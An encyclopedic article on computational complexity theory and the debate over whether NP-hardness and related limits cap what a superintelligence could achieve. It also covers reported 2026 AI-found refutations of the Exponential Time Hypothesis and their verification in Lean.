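# Computational complexity as a limit on what a superintelligence could solve

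## What it means for a problem to be computationally hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much computing, usually measured in steps but sometimes in memory, it takes to solve a problem, and how fast that amount grows as the problem gets bigger. The field took its present form around 1971, when Stephen Cook asked whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That is still its central question. Researchers have since shown that thousands of practical problems in routing, scheduling, design and logic are hard in a precise sense. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of any one of these problems, and finding one would yield quick methods for a great many others.

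People also use these results in arguments about artificial intelligence. A superintelligence would be a system much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. If some problems are hard for every possible computer, they would be hard for that system too, and some people conclude that complexity theory limits what it could do. How strict that limit is depends on what "hard" means, most of which can be explained with the example of a delivery route.

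### Instances, size and running time

A courier must leave a depot, visit each of n addresses once and return to it. The problem is to decide, given any set of addresses, table of distances and limit on the total distance, whether some round trip stays within the limit. One particular set of addresses, with its distances and limit, is an *instance* of the problem. The *input size* is strictly the length of the instance's written description, but for this problem the number of addresses is a convenient substitute. An algorithm's *running time* is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of n, and theorists normally give it for the instance of each size that takes the most steps.

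Trying every order works for a handful of stops, but the number of possible orders grows from about 3.6 million for ten addresses to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A faster method works through groups of addresses, from small to large. For each group, and for each address in it where the courier might finish, the method stores only the shortest route covering the group. It can discard any longer route that visits the same addresses and ends at the same place, because that route can't be part of the best tour. Twenty addresses form about a million groups (2²⁰), and the running time for n addresses grows roughly as 2ⁿ. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, gives this as still about the best known running time for the travelling salesman problem, the textbook name for the courier's task.

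Filling in the distance table is much easier. A standard method finds the shortest drive between every pair of n addresses in about n³ steps, so doubling the number of addresses makes it take eight times as long. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n squares the number of steps, so a million steps become a trillion. A running time is *polynomial* if it stays below some fixed power of n, and *exponential* if n is in the exponent.

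### What a bigger computer buys

Much of the theory rests on a second problem, 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as a row of n on/off switches with a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is off". The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Theorists call the switches variables, the rules clauses and the whole list a formula. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

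Here too, some methods are faster than trying everything. Lecture notes from UNSW in Sydney list the fastest worst-case time as about 1.307ⁿ for an algorithm that uses random choices and 1.328ⁿ for one that does not. The 1.307 comes from an algorithm called PPSZ, after its four inventors. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) describes the algorithm, which goes through the variables in random order. If a small set of clauses already forces the next variable's value, PPSZ sets it accordingly; otherwise it guesses by flipping a coin. In a formula with exactly one solution, each variable is forced with a probability of about 61%, so a run has to guess only some 39% of the variables. All the guesses are right about once in 2⁰·³⁸⁶ⁿ runs, or 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ runs, though each run takes longer than checking a single setting.

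The table compares these growth rates for a machine that can run 10¹⁸ steps and for one that can run a million times as many. It leaves out the slower-growing factors that multiply each rate, so the real limits are lower.

| Running time | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²⁴ steps | Gain from a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 | about 20 more |
| 1.307ⁿ | 154 | 206 | about 52 more |
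| n³ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 times as many |

Doubling the available computing power lets a method that takes 2ⁿ steps handle one more variable, and a method that takes 1.307ⁿ steps handle two or three more. Extra hardware multiplies the largest feasible problem size only when the running time is polynomial, which is the main reason theorists draw the line between easy and hard problems at polynomial time.

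Reading down a column, by contrast, shows that a better algorithm can help far more than any realistic amount of hardware. Going from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ on the smaller machine raises the feasible size from 59 to 154. To match that by brute force, the machine would have to be about 10²⁸ times larger. Better algorithms can also take a long time to find. A random-walk algorithm reached (4/3)ⁿ in 1999, Hertli reached 1.308ⁿ in *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011), and in July 2026 Jiang and Cai lowered the proven base for PPSZ from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578.

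### Easy to check, hard to find

The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The courier's problem is in NP because the route is the proof, and an algorithm can check it by adding up the legs and comparing the total with the limit. A proof of a "no" answer has to rule out every route, and nobody knows a kind of proof that does this and is always as short.

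Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference between finding the best answer and proving that it is the best. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the data could confirm the length, but proving that no shorter tour existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

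Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that finds the answer quickly can also be used to check it. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question. Most researchers expect that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Researchers sometimes show that a problem known to be in NP is also in P. For example, theorists had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

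The hard problems are connected by *reductions*, which are fast translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. In a simplified version of the courier's problem, there is no distance limit, but some pairs of addresses have no road between them. Translating the question "is there a round trip?" into 3-SAT requires one switch for every combination of an address and a position in the route. Turning on a switch means, for example, "this address is the fifth stop". The rules are that each position holds exactly one address and no address fills two positions. There must also be a road between the addresses in neighbouring positions, and between the depot and both the first and last stops.

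Each of these rules mentions one or two switches, except "every position has some address", which mentions n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard trick for shortening that rule. The trick replaces two of its switches, x and y, with a new switch z, adds three short rules that force z to be on exactly when x or y is on, and repeats until the rule is short. Some setting of the switches obeys the finished list exactly when a round trip exists, and the switches that are on show the route.

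A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve this courier's problem fast too. Cook, and independently Leonid Levin, proved that the same holds for every problem in NP, because each can be translated in polynomial time into a satisfiability problem of this kind. A problem that every NP problem can be translated into this way is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. If it is also in NP itself, as 3-SAT is, it is *NP-complete*. Other problems can be proved NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into them. One such translation turns any formula into a road map that has a round trip exactly when the formula has a solution. Giving each road on that map length 1 and each missing road length 2, and setting the limit at n + 1, turns the search for a round trip into the original courier's problem, which is therefore NP-hard too.

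Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT makes it larger. Twenty addresses become at least 400 true/false variables, and a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables would then need more than 10⁴⁶ steps. The method that works directly on routes considers only about a million groups of addresses. A polynomial increase in size doesn't affect whether a problem is in P, but it can greatly increase the exponent in an exponential running time. Computational Complexity gives this as the reason why faster 3-SAT algorithms don't lead to faster ones for the travelling salesman problem.

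Two larger classes cover problems whose "yes" answers may have no short proof. Suppose an opponent closes one road after each leg, and the courier wants a strategy that works whatever the opponent does. Writing the strategy down could take exponential space, since it needs a reply to every sequence of closures. But a machine can decide whether such a strategy exists by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing its memory, which puts the problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the opponent may also reopen roads, play can go on for an exponential number of moves. An algorithm can solve this version by working through every possible position, which puts it in *EXPTIME*, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so at least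 one of these classes must be larger than the one before it, but they do not know which.

### What a hardness theorem leaves open

A typical hardness result shows that a problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every instance of it exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. This claim is strong but narrow, and it leaves four questions open.

A worst-case hardness theorem does not identify which instances are hard. It would still hold if an algorithm could solve all but a few instances of each size quickly. For the Swedish tour, 2ⁿ has more than 7,500 digits, yet researchers found the shortest route and proved that it was the shortest. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) notes that software often solves practical satisfiability problems very efficiently, but takes exponential time on some of them. Showing that typical instances are hard requires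 a different kind of result, about average cases.

The theorem also concerns exact answers, so a near-best answer may be easy to get. By June 2003, eleven months before the final proof, the researchers on the Swedish problem knew that no tour could beat Helsgaun's by more than 69 units, or less than 0.01 per cent, which would have been close enough for a delivery firm. For some problems even rough answers are NP-hard to find, but each of those problems needs its own proof of this.

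"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe growth as n increases without limit, so they don't determine how hard a problem is at *the finite sizes people care about*, such as n = 50 or n = 5,000. In principle, a table of stored answers handles every instance up to any chosen size, though the table would be enormous. Slower growth also doesn't guarantee a gain at practical sizes. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, which would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no such algorithm exists. While the claim was still under independent review, Dias and Lima assumed the proof was correct and worked out its hidden constants. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only once the number of variables and clauses together has more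 than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write down a formula that large, so even if the algorithm refutes the conjecture, it guarantees no gain on any formula of this kind that will ever exist.

Finally, the theorem applies to the problem as stated, and often the problem can be changed. A firm with 120 deliveries can divide the city into ten districts with a van in each. Ten routes of twelve stops involve about 41,000 groups of addresses, against about 10³⁶ for a single route of 120. The ten routes may add up to more driving than the one perfect tour, but the firm may well accept that. Sometimes the real problem is already an easier version of the general one. UNSW's notes give the example of independent set, the task of choosing as many points of a network as possible with no two linked. It stays NP-complete when the network can be drawn without crossing lines, but the time then grows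 exponentially only in √n. The limits that Brunner and colleagues list for the travelling salesman weaken in a similar way when the addresses are points on a plane.

### The same limits for every solver

Complexity theorems apply to algorithms regardless of who or what runs them. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that, according to Quanta Magazine, could represent all possible algorithms. Such a machine can imitate any ordinary computer with only a polynomial slowdown, so a problem outside P for one of them is outside P for all of them. Quantum computers may be an exception for certain problems. The theorems also apply to a human dispatcher working with a map and a pencil. If a computer could simulate the dispatcher's brain with only a polynomial slowdown, which is commonly assumed but unproved, they apply to the dispatcher's experience and intuition too.

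Hardness theorems apply equally to people and machines, so they don't measure the gap between what each can solve. Suppose a person and a machine both solve 3-SAT formulas by trying every setting of the variables, the person at one setting per second and the machine at 10¹⁸. In a day, the person can finish formulas of 16 variables and the machine formulas of 76. The machine's speed adds only 60 variables, but the person would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ years to finish the 76-variable formula, so in practice only the machine can solve it. If the machine instead used an algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, it could handle about 197 variables in a day. The NP-hardness of 3-SAT is compatible with all of these figures, and would also be compatible with a machine that had found shortcuts for most of the formulas people want to solve.

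## The argument that hardness caps superintelligence

When a method takes exponential time, a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger problems. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would change the world much less than its makers hope or its critics fear. No theorem states this conclusion, which depends on several further assumptions, some about algorithms and others about how much a better answer is worth.

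### Who argues for a cap

The clearest academic version of this argument is in Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Walsh argues against a "technological singularity", by which he means a point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. He observes that even exponential growth in performance is too slow for some algorithms. One example is checking every order of a courier's stops. Going from 20 addresses to 21 multiplies the number of orders by 21, which takes between four and five doublings of computing power to offset, and going from 100 to 101 takes between six and seven. A machine whose power doubled every year could handle more addresses over time, but each extra address would take more years of growth than the last. Walsh adds that no amount of growth helps with undecidable problems, for which no algorithm gives the right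 answer in every case.

Walsh also anticipates the usual reply, that much of AI relies on heuristics, which often work well but don't guarantee speed or quality. He holds that heuristics have "fundamental limits" too, and that some classes of problem will defeat even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers. He cites no theorem for this, but he could have cited the PCP theorem. According to the complexity theorist Aaronson (2017) in *P =? NP*, that theorem and the work that followed it show that for many NP problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a reasonable factor of the best one unless P = NP. The strongest form of the argument therefore covers approximate answers as well as exact ones.

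In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He argued only that its intelligence would not undergo runaway exponential growth.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, made a related claim about jobs. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, he wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people who can push back the boundary of hard problems need not fear for their work, at least for now. But those problems are hard for mathematicians too, so their hardness won't protect anyone's job if machines become better than people at making progress on them. By March 2025, according to GeekWire, Myhrvold expected AI to acquire the main ability he thought it still lacked, reasoning with new abstract concepts, though he thought this would take at least one more "miracle".

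More recent versions differ in how much they claim. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term*, the investor Adams (2026) argues that hard problems are common enough in ordinary life to limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, allows that a superintelligence might have better heuristics than ours but adds that the complexity class of its problems would stay the same. Farell (2025) makes the most careful version of the argument in *The Structure of Opacity*, granting that a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding structure, proving theorems and designing experiments, and denying only that it could answer every question. That is easy to accept, but to cap what a superintelligence could achieve, the argument must also show that a mind that isn't omniscient can't be much more effective than a human one.

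### The premises

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the steps that such an argument needs. In slightly condensed form they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger tasks than the others do.
4. Solving a slightly larger task earns only a slightly larger reward.
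5. Slightly larger rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
6. If each AI has only small long-run consequences, so do all AIs together.

The argument concludes that AI can't change much. Gwern was mainly answering the writer Ramez Naam, who applied it to the growth of intelligence itself. Gwern accepts the logic but disputes the premises. The argument needs all of its premises, so one false premise is enough to refute it. Refuting it would show only that this argument doesn't rule out a powerful superintelligence, not that a superintelligence would be powerful.

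Complexity theory bears on only the first three of the six premises, because theorems about running time don't address what an answer is worth.

### Do small advantages have small effects?

Chess offers a way to quantify how better decisions lead to greater rewards. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top chess program in 2016. This 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of about 0.94. If every game ends in a win or a loss and the results are independent, Komodo has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match, even though it cannot find the best move in every position, which would be the computationally hard task.

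A gap of 476 points is large, however, and because ratings are calculated from results, it doesn't measure how much better each of Komodo's moves had to be. Gwern claims that a slight advantage in choosing each move leads to almost certain victory. The same arithmetic makes this plausible, because a small advantage in each game also adds up over a long enough match. A lead of 35 points gives an expected score of only 0.55 per game, but the stronger player wins a five-game match about 59% of the time, a 101-game match about 84% of the time, and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time. This depends on the contest being repeated and on the overall winner taking the prize.

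Thin margins can magnify a small advantage without any direct contest. Suppose a delivery firm takes in $100 million a year and spends $97 million, including $50 million on driving. If better planning software shortens its routes by 2% and driving costs fall in proportion, the firm saves $1 million and its profit rises by a third. Gwern makes this point about shipping companies, whose profit margins are only a few per cent of revenue. But the extra profit may not last, since competitors can buy the same software and cut their prices.

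Small differences in reliability also matter more in longer tasks. If a project takes 100 steps and any blunder ruins it, an agent that blunders on 2% of steps completes about 13% of such projects. At 1% it completes about 37%, and at 0.1% about 90%.

Rewards compound if an agent can use them to earn more. Money that grows at 8% a year instead of 7% is worth about 59% more after fifty years, but rivals would have those fifty years to catch up. Compounding can also stall. Walsh points out that if each improvement to a system is half as large as the one before, the system's intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is true, but the series takes 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10. Neither series is evidence of how real systems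 would improve.

The last premise, that if each AI matters little then many together do too, looks weaker still. A Go champion needs more than 15 years of training, after selection from millions of children, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program. Gwern also suggests that thousands or millions of times more computing power could overcome steep growth in difficulty. This mostly wouldn't work for a single hard instance, because a million copies gain no more than one machine a million times as fast. But most work consists of many separate tasks of moderate size, and the amount finished grows in proportion to the number of copies. A million copies can plan a million delivery rounds at once, for example. The supply of hardware and electricity limits this growth, as does the amount of work people want done.

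### Better heuristics than ours

Aaronson questions whether hardness protects people from superintelligence, since it plausibly limits brains as much as computers. He writes that to defeat humanity, machines would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. They wouldn't need to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

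A commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, gave the example of Go in an online debate with Gwern. Working out who wins from a random position might be impossible even for a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy, but a program that wants to beat people doesn't need to, because its opponents can't either. Gwern objected that this leaves room for the original argument, since machines and people might be equally stuck. I think the objection is fair but limited. Aaronson's remark shows that machines could have a large advantage on hard problems, but showing that they do takes evidence from each field. In chess and Go that evidence is overwhelming. For something like predicting how a government will react to a threat, P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect either a large advantage or a small one.

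Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agrees with Walsh that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but replies that a system doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent. He adds that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good reply, since people can't solve undecidable problems in general either.

The rest of his answer is much weaker. He says machines can avoid most complexity limits by switching to quantum computing or forms of "hypercomputation" that may not have been discovered yet. Hypercomputation means computing things that no Turing machine can compute, and nobody has shown that a physical device could do it. One could dismiss any limit by appealing to undiscovered machines. Quantum computers do exist, but ordinary computers can simulate them, though slowly, so they can't decide undecidable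 problems. Nobody knows how to make them solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either.

In earlier work that he quotes in the same paper, Yampolskiy conceded too much in the other direction. He wrote that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that those solutions will improve only through more hardware, not higher intelligence. Progress on 3-SAT suggests otherwise, at least for running time, because the faster methods came from people devising better algorithms, not from bigger computers.

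### What needs technical evidence

Even if the premises about reward are wrong in general, hardness could still cap what a superintelligence achieves in particular fields. A small advantage in skill is no help on a task where no feasible method makes any progress. How common such tasks are depends partly on whether the instances that matter are hard.

Lance Fortnow is fairly optimistic. He writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while ciphers remain unbroken. Aaronson thinks experience may mislead us here, because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. For example, nobody looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by brute force among all formal proofs of up to a billion lines, although a computer could check any one of them efficiently.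 He adds in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for the best possible solution often leads to the hard instances.

People on both sides sometimes argue without considering problem instances at all. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued against an intelligence explosion by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which Aaronson summarises as the trivial statement that no method beats brute force on random instances of an optimisation problem. The theorem implies little about AI unless the problems it faces are random in that sense. On the other side, *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. Cryptography is a counterexample, since its practical value depends on problems that attackers can't feasibly solve.

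The argument also depends on whether approximate answers suffice. A near-best delivery route will usually do, but a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt a message encrypted with a well-designed cipher, and a proof with one false step may prove nothing. Even where an approximate answer would do, finding one close enough can be hard.

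## Which limits are proved and which are assumed

For some problems, theorists have proved that every possible algorithm is slow. For 3-SAT, the courier's route and most other problems of practical interest, they have not found a fast algorithm and assume that none exists. A limit that has been proved outright is *unconditional* and certainly applies to a superintelligence. A limit that depends on an unproved conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, is *conditional* and applies only if the conjecture is true. In October 2026, two AI companies claimed to have refuted one of the conjectures that theorists had relied on most.

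### A problem that defeats every fast program

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. They constructed a problem whose input is the text of a computer program, n characters long. The correct answer is "no" if the program, when run on its own text, answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, and "yes" if it answers "no" or fails to finish in that time.

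A computer can solve this problem by running the program, counting the steps and giving the opposite answer. That takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, because imitating one step of a program takes several. Now suppose someone claims that a program, Q, always solves the problem within 2ⁿ steps. Q must get the answer wrong when given its own text, because the correct answer is defined as the opposite of Q's. A polynomial-time program fails in the same way. It may need more than 2ⁿ steps when its text is short, but adding meaningless comments makes the text longer without changing what the program does, and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

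Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Reductions extend this to less artificial problems, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board. The underlying proof works because a machine with slightly more than 2ⁿ steps has time to run each faster program and give the opposite answer. Nobody knows how to build that ability into an NP problem, which is one reason P versus NP is still open.

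The theorem guarantees only that each fast program Q fails on some inputs. The inputs the proof identifies are padded copies of Q's own text, and few people would need the answer for those.

### A bound for sentences of 610 symbols

The time hierarchy theorem describes growth, so on its own it doesn't show that any problem of a practical size is out of reach. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved a limit that applies at a practical size, in work that first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis. Their result is about a simple logic for making claims about whole numbers and finite sets of them. A sentence in this logic can state that one number comes right after another or that a number belongs to a set, and can combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". One false sentence is "there is a finite set that contains 0 and, for each of its members, the next number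 too".

An algorithm can decide whether a given sentence of this kind is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that can decide every such sentence of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, each combining two bits into one. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The proof starts from the fact that there are far more yes-or-no functions than small circuits, so some functions need enormous circuits. A short sentence in the logic can define one of those functions and state that its value for a given input is "yes". A small circuit that decided which of these sentences are true would therefore also compute the function, which is impossible.

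A circuit can have answers built into it, so the bound also applies to stored tables and to any amount of preparation. It applies to ordinary computers too, because a circuit with about G × t gates can do whatever a machine with G gates does in t ticks. A computer with as many gates as the Earth has atoms, about 10⁵⁰, could run for 10⁵⁰ ticks and would still get at least one sentence wrong. A program can avoid the bound if it doesn't have to answer every sentence. The program MONA tries to decide sentences of this logic that engineers use to check hardware and software, and it often succeeds because those sentences have much more structure than the hardest ones.

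### Searching without clues

Another unconditional limit has a short proof. Suppose that one of N closed boxes contains a prize, each box is equally likely to hold it, and opening a box is the only way to learn anything. Whatever order a searcher chooses, the prize is equally likely to be in the first box opened, the second or any later one, so the searcher must open (N + 1)/2 boxes on average to find it. If there were one box for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings of 100 switches, the average would be about 6 × 10²⁹ boxes.

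This doesn't prove that 3-SAT is hard, because a solver can read the rules as well as test settings, as PPSZ does. A login page that reports only whether a password is right is more like the closed boxes, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the software or a written copy of the password.

The "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 extend this reasoning to the search for good values of any kind. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options, all methods that never examine the same option twice perform equally well. If three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, there are eight ways to fill them, and four of those have a 1 in the first box. The second box holds a 1 in two of those four and a 0 in the other two, so seeing a 1 in the first box gives no clue about the second. This is why even a method that adapts to what it has seen gains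 nothing on average.

Almost all the cases in that average are unlike real problems. Suppose there are a million options, each good or bad. Listing which are good takes a million bits, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ of the possible lists can be described in 100 fewer bits. By contrast, a table of 55 distances fixes the lengths of all 3.6 million routes through the courier's ten addresses. The theorems don't limit how far a method that exploits this kind of structure can beat brute force.

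### From P ≠ NP to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these proofs shows that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. Such a proof would have to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, and this is where attempts often go wrong. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, reply to a published article that claimed to show satisfiability needs nearly exhaustive search. They object that the article makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

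Even if P ≠ NP is true, it is a weak limit in practice. It would still allow an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power √n steps. For a thousand variables, that is about three billion steps, which a computer can do in a few seconds. An algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps would need about 10¹¹⁶. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) note in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* that NP-complete problems are all equivalent with respect to polynomial time but differ widely in how long they take to solve exactly. Theorists needed a stronger assumption to explain those differences.

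Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. As given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some constant c above zero, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. ETH allows the base of the exponential to fall below 1.307, but not to get arbitrarily close to 1.

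The history of 3-SAT algorithms made a lower limit of this kind plausible. A simple improvement on trying every setting is to pick a rule and try only the seven settings of its three variables, out of eight, that satisfy it. Repeating this takes about 1.913ⁿ steps. The PPZ algorithm of 1997, a simpler forerunner of PPSZ, treats a variable as forced only if a single rule forces it. If a formula has exactly one solution, changing any one variable in that solution breaks some rule. That rule forces the variable when its other two variables come earlier in the random order and have the right values. This happens a third of the time, so a run guesses about two-thirds of the variables, which gives 1.587ⁿ steps. PPSZ forces more variables and so reduces this to 1.307ⁿ, and the base has hardly fallen since 2011.

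PPZ saves less time when rules are longer. With k variables in each rule, it forces only one variable in k, and the time rises to 2 to the power n − n/k, which is 1.866ⁿ for k = 10. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) holds that this loss is unavoidable, meaning that for every base below 2, there is some rule length at which no algorithm achieves that base. The evidence was again a lack of progress. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2012) point out that no algorithm had brought the base below 2 when rules could have any length. Ryan Williams of MIT publicly doubted both hypotheses, and his *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* presents each as the negative answer to a question.

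### How one conjecture came to support hundreds of others

Theorists used ETH to derive limits for other problems by tracking how much a reduction enlarges its input. One such problem is independent set, the task of choosing many points of a network with no two linked. A 3-SAT formula can be translated into a network with three points for each rule, one for each way to satisfy it. Links join the three points for each rule to one another, and also join every pair of points that contradict each other, such as "switch 4 is on" and "switch 4 is off". A formula with m rules has a solution exactly when the network has m points with no links between them.

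The network has 3m points, so an algorithm for independent set whose running time grew more slowly than any exponential would solve 3-SAT in time subexponential in m. This wouldn't by itself contradict ETH, which is stated in terms of the number of variables, because a formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ rules. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane therefore proved the *sparsification lemma*, which replaces the formula with a collection of formulas whose number of rules is only proportional to n. The original has a solution exactly when at least one of them does. The collection may have 2ᵋⁿ members, but ε can be as small as one likes, so solving them all would still take less time than ETH allows. If ETH is true, independent set therefore takes exponential time.

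A reduction that enlarges the input gives a weaker limit. Drawing a formula with s variables and rules on a flat sheet can create about s² crossings, and removing each crossing takes a few extra points. A flat network of N points can then represent only about √N variables and rules, so the limit that follows from ETH has √N rather than N in the exponent. For many problems, the limit found this way matched the best known algorithm, which would explain why nobody had found a faster one. According to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers assumed ETH.

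### The claimed refutations of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and within hours Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Interia reports that both companies' models found their proofs on 16 October. Both papers describe deterministic algorithms that count the solutions of a formula in which each rule mentions at most a fixed number of variables. Counting the solutions also shows whether there are any.

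The stated running time is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), where the constant in the O depends on the length of the rules. As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so for every constant c the running time eventually drops below 2ᶜⁿ. ETH rules out such a running time. But the fraction shrinks very slowly, because √log n grows very slowly.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the solutions of each and multiply, but both include switch 2. The algorithm therefore introduces a number T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. It writes each rule as a formula that equals 1 if a setting satisfies the rule and 0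 if not, multiplies the two formulas and adds up the products over all eight settings. The total is 5 − 2T.

At T = 0 nothing has changed, and the total is the number of solutions. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the two rules can be handled separately and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows a straight line, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 give a total of 5 at T = 0.

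For a large formula the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs its height and several rates of change at several values of T. The formula never separates completely, so the groups of switches share short summaries, such as how many switches in a group are on, and the algorithm tries every combination of summary values. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances these requirements so that each group's share of the switches shrinks as the formula grows.

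*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's method works. The algorithm distributes the formula among K tables of numbers, and each pair of tables shares a string of bits. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible strings, which would take exponential time to add up directly. The algorithm rewrites the requirement that tables agree on their shared strings as a sum of positive and negative terms that are each faster to evaluate, then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the merged tables. Each extra level squares the number of tables and divides the exponent, relative to brute force, by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. K can't exceed the size of the formula, which leads to the √log n in the bound.

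### What has been checked

Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing out every logical step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Kernels can have bugs, and in July 2026 a kernel bug let Lean accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that the developers fixed the bug on 28 July.

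Both ETH proofs have since passed independent checkers run by volunteers, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Neither company had formalised the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one, but outside researchers did so in Lean between 2 and 5 November. OpenAI's sharpest bound was still not fully formalised.

A kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the textbook conjecture, so people have to judge that. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising a public examination, which had reached no verdict by 7 November. Eurasia Review's account, which runs to late November, reports no verdict and notes that taking part in the examination doesn't amount to certifying the result. It also mentions a separate argument against ETH, which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published on 25 November. Given the independent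 checks, an error in the chain of reasoning looks unlikely, and the remaining doubt is mostly about the definitions.

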